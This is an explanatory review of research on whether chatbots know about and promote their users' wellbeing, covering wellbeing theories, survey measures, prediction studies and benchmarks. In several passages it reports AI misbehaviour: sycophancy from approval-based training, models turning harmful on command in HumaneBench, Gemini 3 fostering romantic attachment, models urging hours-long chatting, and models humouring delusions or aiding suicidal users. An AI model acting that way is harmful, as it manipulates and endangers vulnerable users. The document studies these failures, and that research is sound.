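# Do language-model assistants understand and promote their users' wellbeing? The empirical evidence

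## What does it mean for a chatbot to understand and promote wellbeing?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of human writing to produce text. People use them to write code and summarise documents, and to talk about illnesses, marriages and careers. Psychologists, doctors and computer scientists study whether such conversations help people. In this research, wellbeing means how well a person's life is going. Most studies measure it by asking people about their life satisfaction, mood, symptoms, loneliness or sense of purpose.

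### From knowledge to outcome

A woman is offered a highly paid job in a city far from her friends and family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses this choice to show that people weigh one part of their lives against another. If she described the offer to a chatbot and asked whether to leave her current job, a researcher could study four things.

One is knowledge, which researchers test by asking the model questions that have an agreed answer, or by having it predict how people in a survey rated their lives. In her case, this would include knowing how pay, friendship and distance from relatives tend to affect people who move. Another is the response, the text she receives. To respond well, the model has to deal with a person who is excited, has left out many of the facts and may want approval more than an opinion. Uptake is what she does next, such as resigning, staying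 put or calling her sister. The outcome is how she fares months later, compared with how she would have fared without the conversation.

Any of these can go well while the next goes badly. A model may pass a test on friendship and happiness but still congratulate her without mentioning her friends. If it does mention them, she may ignore it. If she follows sensible advice, her new employer may still go bankrupt. She may also thrive for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, having made up her mind before she opened it.

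### What counts as a life going well

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three families (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, and some give priority to what she wants for her life as a whole. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for her whether or not she enjoys or wants them.

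The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give people whatever experiences they liked and make them believe the experiences were real. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, and many people agree, which suggests that something besides feeling matters. Hedonists reply that this intuition may be unreliable. The dispute now has practical importance because a companion chatbot can give a lonely person the feeling of having a friend, and how much that is worth depends on the theory of wellbeing.

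Survey researchers measure several components of wellbeing instead of relying on a single theory. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), part of its guidelines for statistical offices, separates life evaluation (a considered judgement of one's life), affect (feelings at a particular time) and eudaimonia (the sense that what one does is worthwhile, along with competence, autonomy and growth). The usual measure of life evaluation is life satisfaction, a person's overall rating of their own life. Some social scientists treat life satisfaction as wellbeing itself, and a working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that this view amounts to a desire theory about one's life as a whole.

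Research on AI also uses two broader accounts of wellbeing. The first, flourishing, covers every aspect of a life. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, take their definition from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, whose measure for individuals has six domains: happiness and life satisfaction, physical and mental health, purpose, good character, relationships, and financial security. The paper's own framework divides wellbeing differently and adds a spiritual and a planetary dimension. The second account, self-determination theory, holds that people do well when their surroundings support three psychological needs: autonomy (acting as one thinks best), competence (feeling capable) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) applies this theory to chatbots.

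Suppose the chatbot tells the woman that she has earned this, should accept, and can fly home once a month. If feelings are what count, the answer helps her that evening, and its later effect depends on whether ordinary days in the new city are pleasant or lonely. Her life satisfaction could move in the opposite direction, since people can be tired and homesick most of the week and still judge that their life is on the right course. On the flourishing account, her finances improve and her relationships probably suffer. VanderWeele's measure treats money as a means to the other domains, and Ruan and colleagues warn against letting a gain in one domain hide a serious loss in another. Under self-determination theory, the answer is flawed however the move turns out, because it pushed her towards a decision that was hers to make. A reply of mostly questions would have supported her autonomy better,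 though it would probably have done less for her mood.

Such disagreements turn up in data too. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed answers from 467 active users of conversational AI and sorted them into five profiles, from people who treat it as a tool to people with an intimate bond. Closer companionship went strongly with satisfaction of the need for relatedness and only weakly with loneliness. A researcher who had measured relatedness alone would have had a much tidier story. (These people chose how to use AI, so the comparison cannot show that companionship caused either result.)

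### The questionnaires

The standard life-satisfaction question, as worded in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", with answers from 0 to 10. The WHO-5, a free questionnaire from the World Health Organization (WHO, 2024), has five statements about the past two weeks, such as having felt calm and relaxed. Scores range from 0 to 100, and a score below 50 suggests a need for further assessment. The PHQ-9 measures how often nine symptoms of depression have troubled a person over the past two weeks, on a scale from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety, on a scale from 0 to 21, and the PHQ-4 is a short version of both with four questions in total. The common short loneliness scale covers how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. Many papers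 call it the UCLA three-item scale, but Britain's Office for National Statistics withdrew that label in 2025 in a notice on its *Measuring loneliness* (2018).

The PHQ-9 measures symptoms of depression, and a high score does not establish a diagnosis. A cut-off of 10 identifies 88% of people whom a clinician's interview would diagnose with major depression, but it also wrongly flags 12% of those without it. Where 7% of people have major depression, only about one in three of those who score 10 or higher has it. A drop in average PHQ-9 scores in a chatbot trial therefore means fewer or milder symptoms, but not necessarily fewer people with major depression.

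Self-report is the only measure of wellbeing that comes from the person living the life. The OECD advises statistical offices never to accept one household member's answers about another's wellbeing. Self-reports also predict what people later do. The OECD notes that job dissatisfaction predicts resignation and marital dissatisfaction predicts divorce. The woman's rating of her present job therefore reflects more than her mood that night.

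These measures have several weaknesses. People use scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5, although the OECD describes a consensus that the data remain meaningful. Answers also depend on how the survey is conducted. People report higher wellbeing by telephone than face to face, and the ONS found that asking directly about loneliness before the three indirect questions changes the results. Some people will not admit to being lonely. In British data, the Health Foundation's *The missing lonely* found that 13% of people were lonely by the indirect questions and 9% by the direct one. Questions about how someone felt yesterday suit samples of thousands, in which unusual days average out, but most laboratory studies are far smaller.

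Even an honest answer to a question about wellbeing can leave out something important. The ONS distinguishes loneliness, which is a feeling, from isolation, which concerns how much company a person has. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening could feel less lonely while seeing fewer people, and Ruan and colleagues worry that this would erode the ability to connect with others before any change showed up on a loneliness questionnaire. A person's contentment may also rest on false beliefs.

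### Trials and automated graders

Before-and-after questionnaires cannot isolate the effect of a conversation, because people tend to seek advice at bad times, many of which pass on their own. A randomised controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions at random. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ on average only in what the experimenters gave them. Quirks in how people use a rating scale also affect each group about equally.

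Imagine a trial with 200 people who all face a decision about a job. Chance sends 100 of them to discuss it with a chatbot and 100 to write about it in a private journal. A month later the chatbot group averages 6.8 on the life-satisfaction question and the journal group 6.4. Answers in each group have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 2 points. The standardised effect is the difference divided by the spread:

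(6.8 − 6.4) / 2 = 0.2

An effect of 0.2 puts the average chatbot user at about the 58th percentile of the journal group. Dividing by the standard deviation makes results comparable across scales. On the WHO-5, if the standard deviation were 20 points, an effect of 0.2 would be a difference of 4 points. An effect this small could also arise by chance. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.08 to 0.48, which includes zero. A trial would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.2.

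The effect here is measured relative to the control condition, journal writing. The same chatbot scores would give an effect of 0.3 against people who did nothing and averaged 6.2, and −0.1 against people who talked to a good friend and averaged 7.0. A trial may also lack the comparison that readers most want. Ruan and colleagues point to an experiment that compared ways of using a chatbot, such as text and voice, but had no group that abstained. Such a design can rank the ways of using a chatbot, but it can't show whether any of them is better than not using one.

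Measuring the effect of following advice is also difficult, even when a trial randomises who receives it, because participants choose whether to follow it. Those who do may have been more hopeful or better organised to begin with, so comparing them with those who don't reintroduces the selection bias that randomisation removed.

Trials are slow and expensive, so many studies assess only the chatbot's responses, using an automated grader, a language model that scores conversations against written criteria. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) used gpt-5.4 to grade conversations between chatbots and seven simulated help-seekers. The grader rated from 1 to 7 how far each chatbot supported or frustrated the needs identified in self-determination theory. On support for autonomy, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded, averaged 4.9, while Mistral Medium averaged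 3.76. Automated graders make it easier to compare many models on the same cases, but their scores are still one model's ratings of another's text, so it matters whether human judges agree with them. Because the help-seekers were simulated, the scores describe how the chatbots behaved and cannot show whether anyone's needs were better or worse met.

### How an assistant is made

Developers build an assistant in two stages. In the first, a neural network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous collection of text. This text includes medical textbooks, research on happiness, advice columns and long forum threads by people who were glad they moved for a job or regretted it. The network predicts such writing better if it learns how events and choices tend to affect people's lives. It could therefore acquire a good deal of knowledge about wellbeing at this stage without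 anyone intending to teach it.

The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method, in which raters compare candidate answers to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Further training then makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. This works well when the rater can judge the result immediately, as with a summary. But a rater comparing two replies to the woman with the job offer never learns how she is doing a year later. If the rater prefers the warmer reply, training favours warmth, regardless of what the network learned in the first stage about people who leave their friends behind.

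Anderson and colleagues call this a credit-assignment problem. Models are trained on approval because it is immediate and plentiful, while the outcomes that matter appear later and few developers collect data on them. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, the comforting reply is defensible and is rated above the alternative. Over some weeks, the replies together delay an honest look at the situation, but no rating of a single reply penalises that delay. Training on approval can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the facts support.

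The position paper gives a reason to expect a gap between knowledge and response, but does not measure its size. Raters may like candour, and developers can also instruct them to reward it or can train models on other signals.

People have written down what they wanted, what they did and how they felt about it afterwards, in far greater quantity than any counsellor could read. The hopeful view is that this record is enough, and that a model trained on it might need little more than the right question. But the people who write about leaving a job or a marriage are not a representative sample of those who leave. The record also best supports claims about people in general, and the woman has told the chatbot perhaps two hundred words about herself, which may be too little to tell whether those claims apply to her.

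The other doubt is whether a model would act on what it knows about wellbeing. People can fail to act on what they know too, and Anderson and colleagues mention the smoker who enjoys the habit but disdains it. In a model, the obstacle would be training that rewards something else. They propose that developers offer at least one optional mode aimed at users' long-term wellbeing, with roles such as a coach who challenges the user. They take seriously the objection that this invites paternalism. They answer that users should choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and be able to overrule it, but concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can hold firm views about what is good for a person and also hold that nobody may impose it on her.

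If written knowledge is enough for a model to promote wellbeing, models that know more about what makes lives go well should give advice that leaves people better off, without special training for it. If acting on the knowledge is the hard part, models could keep improving on the tests without leaving their users any better off.

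## Do language models know what makes people's lives go well?

There is no standard exam on living well, so researchers test models' knowledge of wellbeing less directly, for example by asking them to explain concepts. *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had ten models explain 2,194 concepts from mental, physical and social wellbeing, once for the general public and once for experts. Two other models graded the explanations from 1 to 5. The larger models defined the concepts well for lay readers. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.72 for accuracy with this audience, but 3.41 when it wrote for experts. All four larger models were weak at practical advice, and every model explained social concepts least well. The graders checked accuracy against Wikipedia and dictionary definitions, so a high accuracy score shows little more than that a model can define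 the terms.

### Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, ran a harder test. They drew 64,000 people from the 2017–2022 World Values Survey, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. For each person, they wrote a short profile from the person's country and up to 46 survey answers, on subjects such as age, education, job, income, health, religion, trust in government and sense of freedom. Four models then predicted that person's life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10: Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. All four are now well out of date.

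For comparison, the researchers used linear regression, a standard statistical method that predicts each person's rating from a weighted sum of their answers. They chose the weights that best fit the real ratings in 80% of the sample, then tested the predictions on the rest. The predictions were off by 1.37 points on average, as were those of Lasso, a variant that drops answers that add little. GPT and LLaMA were off by 1.57 points, and Gemma, the least accurate, by 1.80.

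The paper compares the largest gap, 0.43 points, to the effect of losing a job or getting married. That comparison is harsh on the models, because the regression had learned from about 51,000 people's answers to the same question it had to predict, while the models had only their general training. The best two models' errors were still within 0.2 points of the regression's. The models were also told that the scale ran from 0 to 10, when the survey's scale runs from 1 to 10, which may have added a little error. Even the regression, which was fitted to the survey, missed by 1.37 points, so 46 facts about a person leave much of their satisfaction unexplained, whatever the method.

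The language models' errors were largest for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, who have the most to gain from good advice. Regression showed the same pattern, since any method that predicts values near the average will miss the extremes, but the problem was worse for the language models.

To find the source of the models' errors, the researchers fitted one regression to people's real ratings and another to each model's predictions, then compared the weights. Education matters little in the real ratings once the regression accounts for income, health and other circumstances, but satisfaction rose steeply with education in the models' predictions. The models also put too much weight on how important a person considers democracy, and they exaggerated the harm from unemployment and poor health. They put too little weight on income and on perceived freedom (a person's sense of control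 over their own life), which correlates strongly with satisfaction in the survey.

The models also understated the differences between countries. Among people in similar circumstances, average satisfaction ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of that level. They did not reproduce the well-documented tendency of Latin Americans to rate their lives highly, and they placed Ethiopia and Zimbabwe only modestly below average. Satisfaction also rises more steeply with income in less developed countries. All four models predicted nearly the same rise everywhere, so they underestimated how strongly income is related to satisfaction in those countries.

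Errors were smaller in countries with higher incomes and more internet users. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models learned mainly from text about rich, well-connected societies. That is plausible, but survey answers may also be less reliable in some poorer countries, which would raise any method's error. For example, Powdthavee (2026) left Iraq out of the main comparison of countries in a later study, *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, because many Iraqi respondents had nearly identical scores for income and satisfaction.

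The researchers closed part of the gap by telling Claude, in one sentence, that people in sub-Saharan Africa tend to report lower life satisfaction than people in many other regions. Its predictions for Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe fell towards the real figures but did not reach them. Its predictions for Latin America also shifted, although the sentence had not mentioned that region.

### Do the models go by what sounds right?

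Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspected that models overrate education because they rely on how closely words are associated in text. People write about education as a mark of success, so a model would link it to a good life regardless of what surveys find. The researchers tested this in a preregistered experiment, meaning they published their plan before analysing the data.

The experiment used invented facts that the models could not already know. In one of its four scenarios, the researchers gave a model fake research papers reporting that people who listen to unicorn voices are more satisfied with life and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They also used five statements that the fake papers did not cover, which moved gradually in meaning from the unicorn voices to the dinosaur companion. These included hearing messages from mythical beings and keeping an ancient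 dragon as a pet. The researchers then added one statement at a time to real people's profiles and asked the model to predict each person's life satisfaction.

The predictions of GPT, Gemma and LLaMA changed gradually across the range from unicorns to dinosaurs, even though the papers covered only those two ends. Swapping the papers' conclusions reversed the trend, and fake papers on unrelated subjects produced no trend. Claude's predictions leaned the same way, but so slightly that they did not differ significantly from its predictions without any papers.

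The paper concludes that the models rely on linguistic association instead of conceptual understanding. The experiment is better evidence that they use association than that they lack understanding. Someone who knew only that unicorn voices were good for people and dinosaur voices bad might also guess that a dragon's effect would be closer to a dinosaur's. Generalising from similar cases is often sensible, and the models had nothing better to go on in this experiment. The experiment also doesn't show that the same habit caused the error about education, where models have plenty of evidence to draw on. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), Claude was the only one of the four models that did not predict a strong effect of education, and it also generalised least. This suggests a link, but with four models it could easily be a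 coincidence.

### Newer models and other cultures

Powdthavee's 2026 study used six recent models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 93,901 people from 66 countries. With each step up a ten-step income ladder, satisfaction rose by 0.217 points in the survey and by between 0.239 and 0.284 points in the models' predictions. The newer models therefore slightly overstated the slope, whereas the older ones had understated it. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the earlier study measured the weight of income with other circumstances held equal and the later one measured the simple slope. A model could get the simple slope about right while giving too much weight to things that go with income, such as social class.

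The newer models' predictions still varied too little from person to person. Within income groups, real ratings had an average standard deviation of 2.17 points, compared with 1.64 for Gemini's predictions and about 0.9 to 1.0 for the other five models'. Part of this gap is expected, because predictions of the most likely value usually vary less than the real values, and Powdthavee found that regression also narrowed the range. The models did correctly predict that satisfaction varies more among poor people than among richer ones, and more among the unemployed than among people with jobs.

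Other studies find that models are still weak on cultural differences. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) placed models' answers on a standard map of the world's values. When models were asked to answer as a "typical person", their answers fell among those of Catholic European countries. Naming another country moved the answers toward that country's, but not far enough. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) bases its conclusion on a comparison of models' estimates with survey averages for 150 everyday scenarios. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that simulated answers to the European Social Survey reflected general ideas about a country more than the views of the person described.

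Such errors can change which traits appear to go with happiness. Ke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Simulating Regional Psychological Structures*, used DeepSeek to generate 2,943 virtual people who matched the participants in a Chinese national survey. Extraverts tended to be happier among the real participants but less happy among the virtual ones. A chatbot that relied on the simulated pattern might advise sociable people to spend more time alone.

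### Choosing between whole lives

Another way to test a model is to see whether it can predict what people want. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of short life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. One story follows Mia, who tours the South in a folk band with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The researchers used 28 such stories and randomly varied the main character's age at death (from 60 to 90), income, and whether they had a hard time at work or enjoyed good health. The final sample, weighted to resemble the adult population, had 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it to answer as an adult American. The survey's results were still unpublished, so the model could not have learned them from its training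 text.

The score is a correlation. Because people chose the two stories in a pair about equally often overall, it is the share of cases in which two choices agree minus the share in which they differ. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 61% of the time and differed 39% of the time, which gives a score of 0.22. GPT-5.4 scored 0.33 against a person's choice when it answered at once and 0.36 when it reasoned first, or roughly 66% and 68% agreement. The model's answer therefore predicted which life a person would pick better than another person's choice did.

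That sounds more impressive than it is, for two reasons that the authors set out themselves. People are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again about four weeks later, their two choices correlated at only 0.49. The authors assume that a person sometimes picks at random. Two answers from the same person can agree beyond chance only if neither was random, so the share of random answers, r, follows from

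(1 − r)² = 0.49, which gives r = 0.30

By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 answered at random 9% of the time, or 6% when it reasoned first. People also have different tastes. With the randomness removed, the paper estimates that about 80% of people prefer one life in a typical pair and 20% prefer the other. The model therefore has an advantage over another person in predicting a stranger's choice, because it can pick the life most people prefer, while the other person picks the one they prefer themselves.

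A model that always knew the majority's preference, but had GPT-5.4's small amount of randomness, would score about 0.38, which the paper treats as the best possible score. GPT-5.4's score of 0.326, before rounding, is 86% of that. The paper interprets this as the share of pairs in which GPT-5.4 had identified what most people prefer. With reasoning, the share is 92%. Both percentages have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the true figures could be close to 100% or a good deal lower.

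The researchers also worked out what each feature of a life was worth in income. The value of extra years, for example, is the cut in income people would accept to get them. They did this for longevity and hardship at work, and for each story as a whole, meaning everything in it that did not vary, such as family, friends, career and hobbies.

| | People | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
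|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with another person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with own choice when asked again | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Value of longevity, compared with people's | – | 44% higher | 126% higher |
| Value of hardship at work, compared with people's | – | 32% lower | 75% higher |

GPT-5.4 matched people most closely on the value of whole life stories. When it answered immediately, without reasoning first, its values explained 84% of the variation in people's. Abdel Haq and colleagues stress that they could not statistically distinguish its immediate answers on longevity and hardship from people's, but these comparisons are imprecise. Its value for longevity could be anywhere from about 2% below people's to about 91% above. People's choices were too noisy to show how much they valued good health or era of birth. Other OpenAI models' values for longevity ranged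 from 72% below people's to 42% above. Reasoning first made GPT-5.4 better at predicting people's choices but worse at estimating how much they valued the factors behind those choices. The order of the two stories swayed its immediate answers about five times as strongly as it swayed people, and in the opposite direction.

The study shows that a recent model can predict fairly well which lives Americans find attractive, including rough trade-offs that no one had published. How this bears on wellbeing depends on the theory of wellbeing. For a desire theorist, what people want from life is direct evidence of what is good for them. A hedonist would care about how Mia's days felt, which respondents could only imagine in the couple of minutes they spent on each pair.

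GPT-5.4 could predict what most people would choose, but personal details hardly helped it predict an individual's choices, which matters a great deal for advice. The researchers repeated the test after telling the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another round, they added the person's answers to eight questions about such things as risk, money, hard work and the wish for a long life. These details changed many of the model's choices, but with all of them included, the score for immediate answers rose only from 0.33 to 0.36, and the score for reasoned answers fell from 0.36 to 0.33.

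### From correlates to causes

The woman with the job offer needs to know what would cause her life to go better or worse, which neither kind of study measured. Something can correlate with wellbeing without causing it, in which case changing it would not make a life better or worse. Perceived freedom correlates strongly with life satisfaction, but some of that link may exist because being contented makes people feel more in control. Some may also come from temperament, since a cheerful person is likely to give high answers to both questions.

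This also limits what we can conclude about advice from the 64-country study. Its regression holds income and health equal, so it leaves out any benefit education brings through higher pay or better health. Education could therefore have a small weight in the regression and still be well worth having. The models did make an error in predicting survey answers, but this doesn't show that a chatbot overrates education when it tells someone to finish a degree.

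Powdthavee tested something closer to the woman's question by changing only the income in 2,000 profiles and asking Claude Sonnet 5 for new predictions. Each step up in income raised the prediction by 0.154 points, so a job that moved her up three steps would raise hers by nearly half a point. But a profile with a higher income describes someone who already lives on it, not a woman who has just left her friends behind to get a raise.

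Experiments are the best source of evidence on causes, and some researchers have tested whether models can predict their results. Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, used data on 59,508 people in 62 countries from a test of 11 interventions to change attitudes and behaviour on climate change. Three small, older models did fairly well at estimating people's beliefs and policy support in each country, but poorly at estimating the effects of the interventions. Averaged over beliefs, policy support and action, their estimates of the effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice the error of a regression. The countries whose attitudes GPT-4o mini matched best were mostly not those where it estimated the effects best. Prompting the models to reason from a theory of environmental behaviour cut the errors in the estimated effects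 by between a third and two-fifths.

The models also overestimated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking action was 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's simulations and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt. If models make the same error about health or relationships, they will overestimate the benefit of advice that persuades people without changing what they do.

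Climate attitudes are very different from wellbeing, and newer models may do better. Powdthavee cites a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues, which found that models can rank the effects of experimental treatments roughly correctly but misjudge their size. The ranking may be enough for advice, since someone choosing between joining a choir and keeping a diary mainly needs to know which is likely to help more.

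Even a correct ranking would hold only for people on average, and the life-stories study gives some reason to doubt that a model could adapt it to an individual. No one can observe how the woman would have fared in both cities, so her case alone can't show whether a model was right about her. Researchers could still test the skill across many people by having a model pick the more promising of two activities for each participant, assigning the activities at random, and checking whether participants who got the model's pick did better than those who got the other activity. Such a trial would be feasible for joining a choir or keeping a diary, but not for moving to another city.

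## Do chatbots put users' wellbeing first when they answer?

A model's knowledge of pay, friendship and moving to another city can help someone deciding whether to take a job offer only if it shapes the model's reply. Researchers test this by grading models' answers to messages that a worried or undecided person might send. In most of these tests, the user is invented. Developers run similar tests on their own models, and HealthBench grades health conversations against criteria written by doctors.

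### HumaneBench

Building Humane Technology, a public benefit corporation, released HumaneBench in November 2025. The test has 800 scenarios, such as a teenager asking whether to skip meals to lose weight, or someone short of money asking about a payday loan. *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* (Rumage, 2025) lists the eight principles behind the grading: respect for users' attention, meaningful choices, human capabilities, dignity and safety, healthy relationships, long-term wellbeing, honesty, and equity and inclusion. An automated grader scores each reply from −1 to 1, where a negative score means that the reply works against the user.

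Each model answered under three conditions: with no special instructions, with a system prompt to prioritise the humane principles, and with one to disregard them.

Results have been reported for two versions of the test. Building Humane Technology's *Can AI Be Humane?* reports on 14 models. All of them scored above 0.5 by default, and they improved by an average of 17% when told to prioritise the principles. When told to disregard the principles, 71% turned harmful and three models held firm. ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails* reports on 15 models, with an average improvement of 16%. In that version, 67% turned harmful and four held firm (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1). Both harmful percentages correspond to ten models, so the larger version appears to have added one model that held firm.

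The models' most common weakness was failing to respect users' attention. Even by default, they encouraged people who had been chatting for hours to continue instead of suggesting a break.

### What the three conditions show

The second condition, in which a system prompt tells the model to put wellbeing first, is the most informative about the gap between what a model knows and how it responds. A system prompt does not retrain the model, so if the answer improves, the model was already able to give the better one. Its default reply must then fall short for some reason other than ability, such as post-training that rewards something else.

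That inference depends on whether the instruction changed only the model's priorities or also revealed the grading criteria. HumaneBench cannot separate these effects, because the prompt and the grading used the same eight principles. If a student plans to stay up all night before an exam, a model prompted to consider long-term wellbeing may urge the student to sleep, which is probably good advice. If the prompt also mentions respecting the user's attention, the model may add that the student should take a break from the chat, which would earn credit whether or not the student needed to hear it.

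The models were able to produce replies that scored higher, but because the instruction and the grading shared criteria, it is less certain that those replies would have been better for users. A stricter experiment would tell the model only to put the user's wellbeing first, and would have people who had never seen that instruction write the grading criteria. It would also need a condition in which the prompt only asked the model to answer carefully, because almost any request for care might raise the score.

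The size of the gain is also hard to interpret, because a percentage change on a scale that runs through zero depends heavily on the starting point. A rise of 0.1 is a 20% gain for a model that starts at 0.5, but a 12.5% gain for one that starts at 0.8.

The shared criteria matter even more in the third condition, because a model that obeys an instruction to disregard the principles will score badly on them almost by definition. The result mainly measures obedience, and the models that resisted are more informative than the ten that complied. Rumage reports that the researchers meant the condition to simulate how a user's language or behaviour might steer a model, for example by expressing loneliness. But a lonely user does not usually order a chatbot to disregard her interests. The condition is closer to the situation of a company that writes the system prompt for its own companion app.

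The results are worrying for such a company's customers. Under the third condition, Gemini 3 was asked how it would answer a user who wondered whether it had feelings. It wrote that its conversations with the user were different from all its others and asked whether the user felt a spark too. A model needs some grasp of what makes people attached to write that, so knowledge about people's needs can be used to serve the user or the company.

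### Whose idea of flourishing?

HumaneBench's principles are one organisation's view of how a chatbot should behave. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, from July 2025, is instead based on VanderWeele's measure of how people's lives are going. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) describes its 1,229 questions on seven dimensions, the measure's six domains plus faith. Some questions have a correct answer, including ones from professional licensing exams, so part of the score measures knowledge rather than how a model treats people. Language models acting as experts in each dimension grade the replies to open-ended questions. They also select other dimensions as relevant and grade the reply on those, so a reply about money can gain or lose points for how it addresses character.

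*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 28 models in an early round scored from the high 40s to the high 80s out of 100. They did best on finances and health and worst on faith, relationships and purpose. The benchmark combines scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. This is meant to stop strength in one area from making up for weakness in another, but the penalty is mild. A model with 85 in six dimensions and 40 in the seventh would get about 76, compared with 79 for an ordinary average.

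Skytland and colleagues, most of whom work at Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, then gave 20 models a revised set of 807 questions. They graded the answers twice, once by general criteria and once by Christian ones, with the graders acting as Christian experts. Under the Christian criteria, scores were about 17 points lower overall and 31 points lower on faith. They argue that the models default to "Procedural Secularism", which means avoiding religious commitments, putting individual autonomy first and using therapeutic language. They also argue that no grading standard is neutral and that a chatbot consulted by millions of people gradually teaches them what to value.

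The experiment supports the first of those claims well, because changing the standard changed the scores a lot. It is weaker evidence that models have a particular secular outlook, because almost any added requirement lowers scores, and a Buddhist or strictly atheist standard might have lowered them as much. The paper also attributes the gap to training that rewards broad acceptability, but the experiment compared grading criteria, not training methods.

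The dispute affects the replies users get. Suppose the woman with the job offer is a devout Christian and has not said so. A reply about savings, friends and career prospects might score well on the general criteria but omit what she would consider the main question, whether God is calling her to go. If she is not religious, a reply that raised her calling would probably annoy her. A chatbot could serve her in either case by asking what matters to her, but a test that grades a single reply to a single message ends before the chatbot can use her answer.

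### Advice from chatbots and from people

Chatbots that score low may still give better advice than people would otherwise get. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' advice with comments on the Reddit forum r/getdisciplined, which has more than two million members. The researchers drew 50 requests for advice at random from 300 popular ones. For each, they took the top-rated comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters were people who give advice in their work, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, and they did not know which source had written each reply.

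Raters ranked advice from both GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-rated comments for overall effectiveness, and by a wider margin when asked which advice would do the most good in the long run. They preferred the AI replies even though they could often tell which ones came from AI. GPT-5 was slightly less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o did better on every other measure, even though GPT-5 is newer and generally more capable.

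The comparison favours the models in some ways. Raters scored each reply on whether it was clear and thorough, but a Reddit comment is one stranger's contribution to a thread and isn't meant to cover everything. The threads were also old enough that some may have been in the models' training text. The study covered everyday problems with self-discipline and left out posts about crises or self-harm. Finally, a popular comment from a stranger is a lower standard than advice from a long-time friend.

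A larger reservation is that the raters were only predicting long-term benefit. None of them had the problem in question, and nobody tried the advice. The second part of the study also gives a reason to be careful with raters' preferences. When a model revised the advice under an expert's guidance, the result was less sycophantic, but raters did not consistently prefer it. They more reliably preferred advice in which a model had filled the gaps by itself. Anderson and colleagues have the same worry about relying on preferences in post-training.

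### Stigma and danger in mental-health conversations

There is much less room for disagreement about what a good reply is when a user is suicidal than when a user wants everyday advice, so conversations with suicidal users test more directly whether models apply their knowledge.

Chatbots can recognise a good reply to a suicidal person. In July 2024 Ryan McBain and other researchers at RAND, a research institute, gave three models a test that professionals also take, which involves judging how suitable different replies are. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet outscored people who had recently completed training in suicide intervention, and did better than psychiatrists and other mental-health professionals had in earlier studies. ChatGPT scored about as well as master's-level counsellors, and Gemini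 about as well as school staff who had not yet had the training.

In the peer-reviewed 2025 paper *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Jared Moore and colleagues described people with various mental health conditions to several models and asked questions such as how willing the models would be to work closely with each person. The models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression, and newer and larger models were no better. In simulated therapy, some models went along with delusions, or missed hints of suicidal intent and supplied the information the user wanted.

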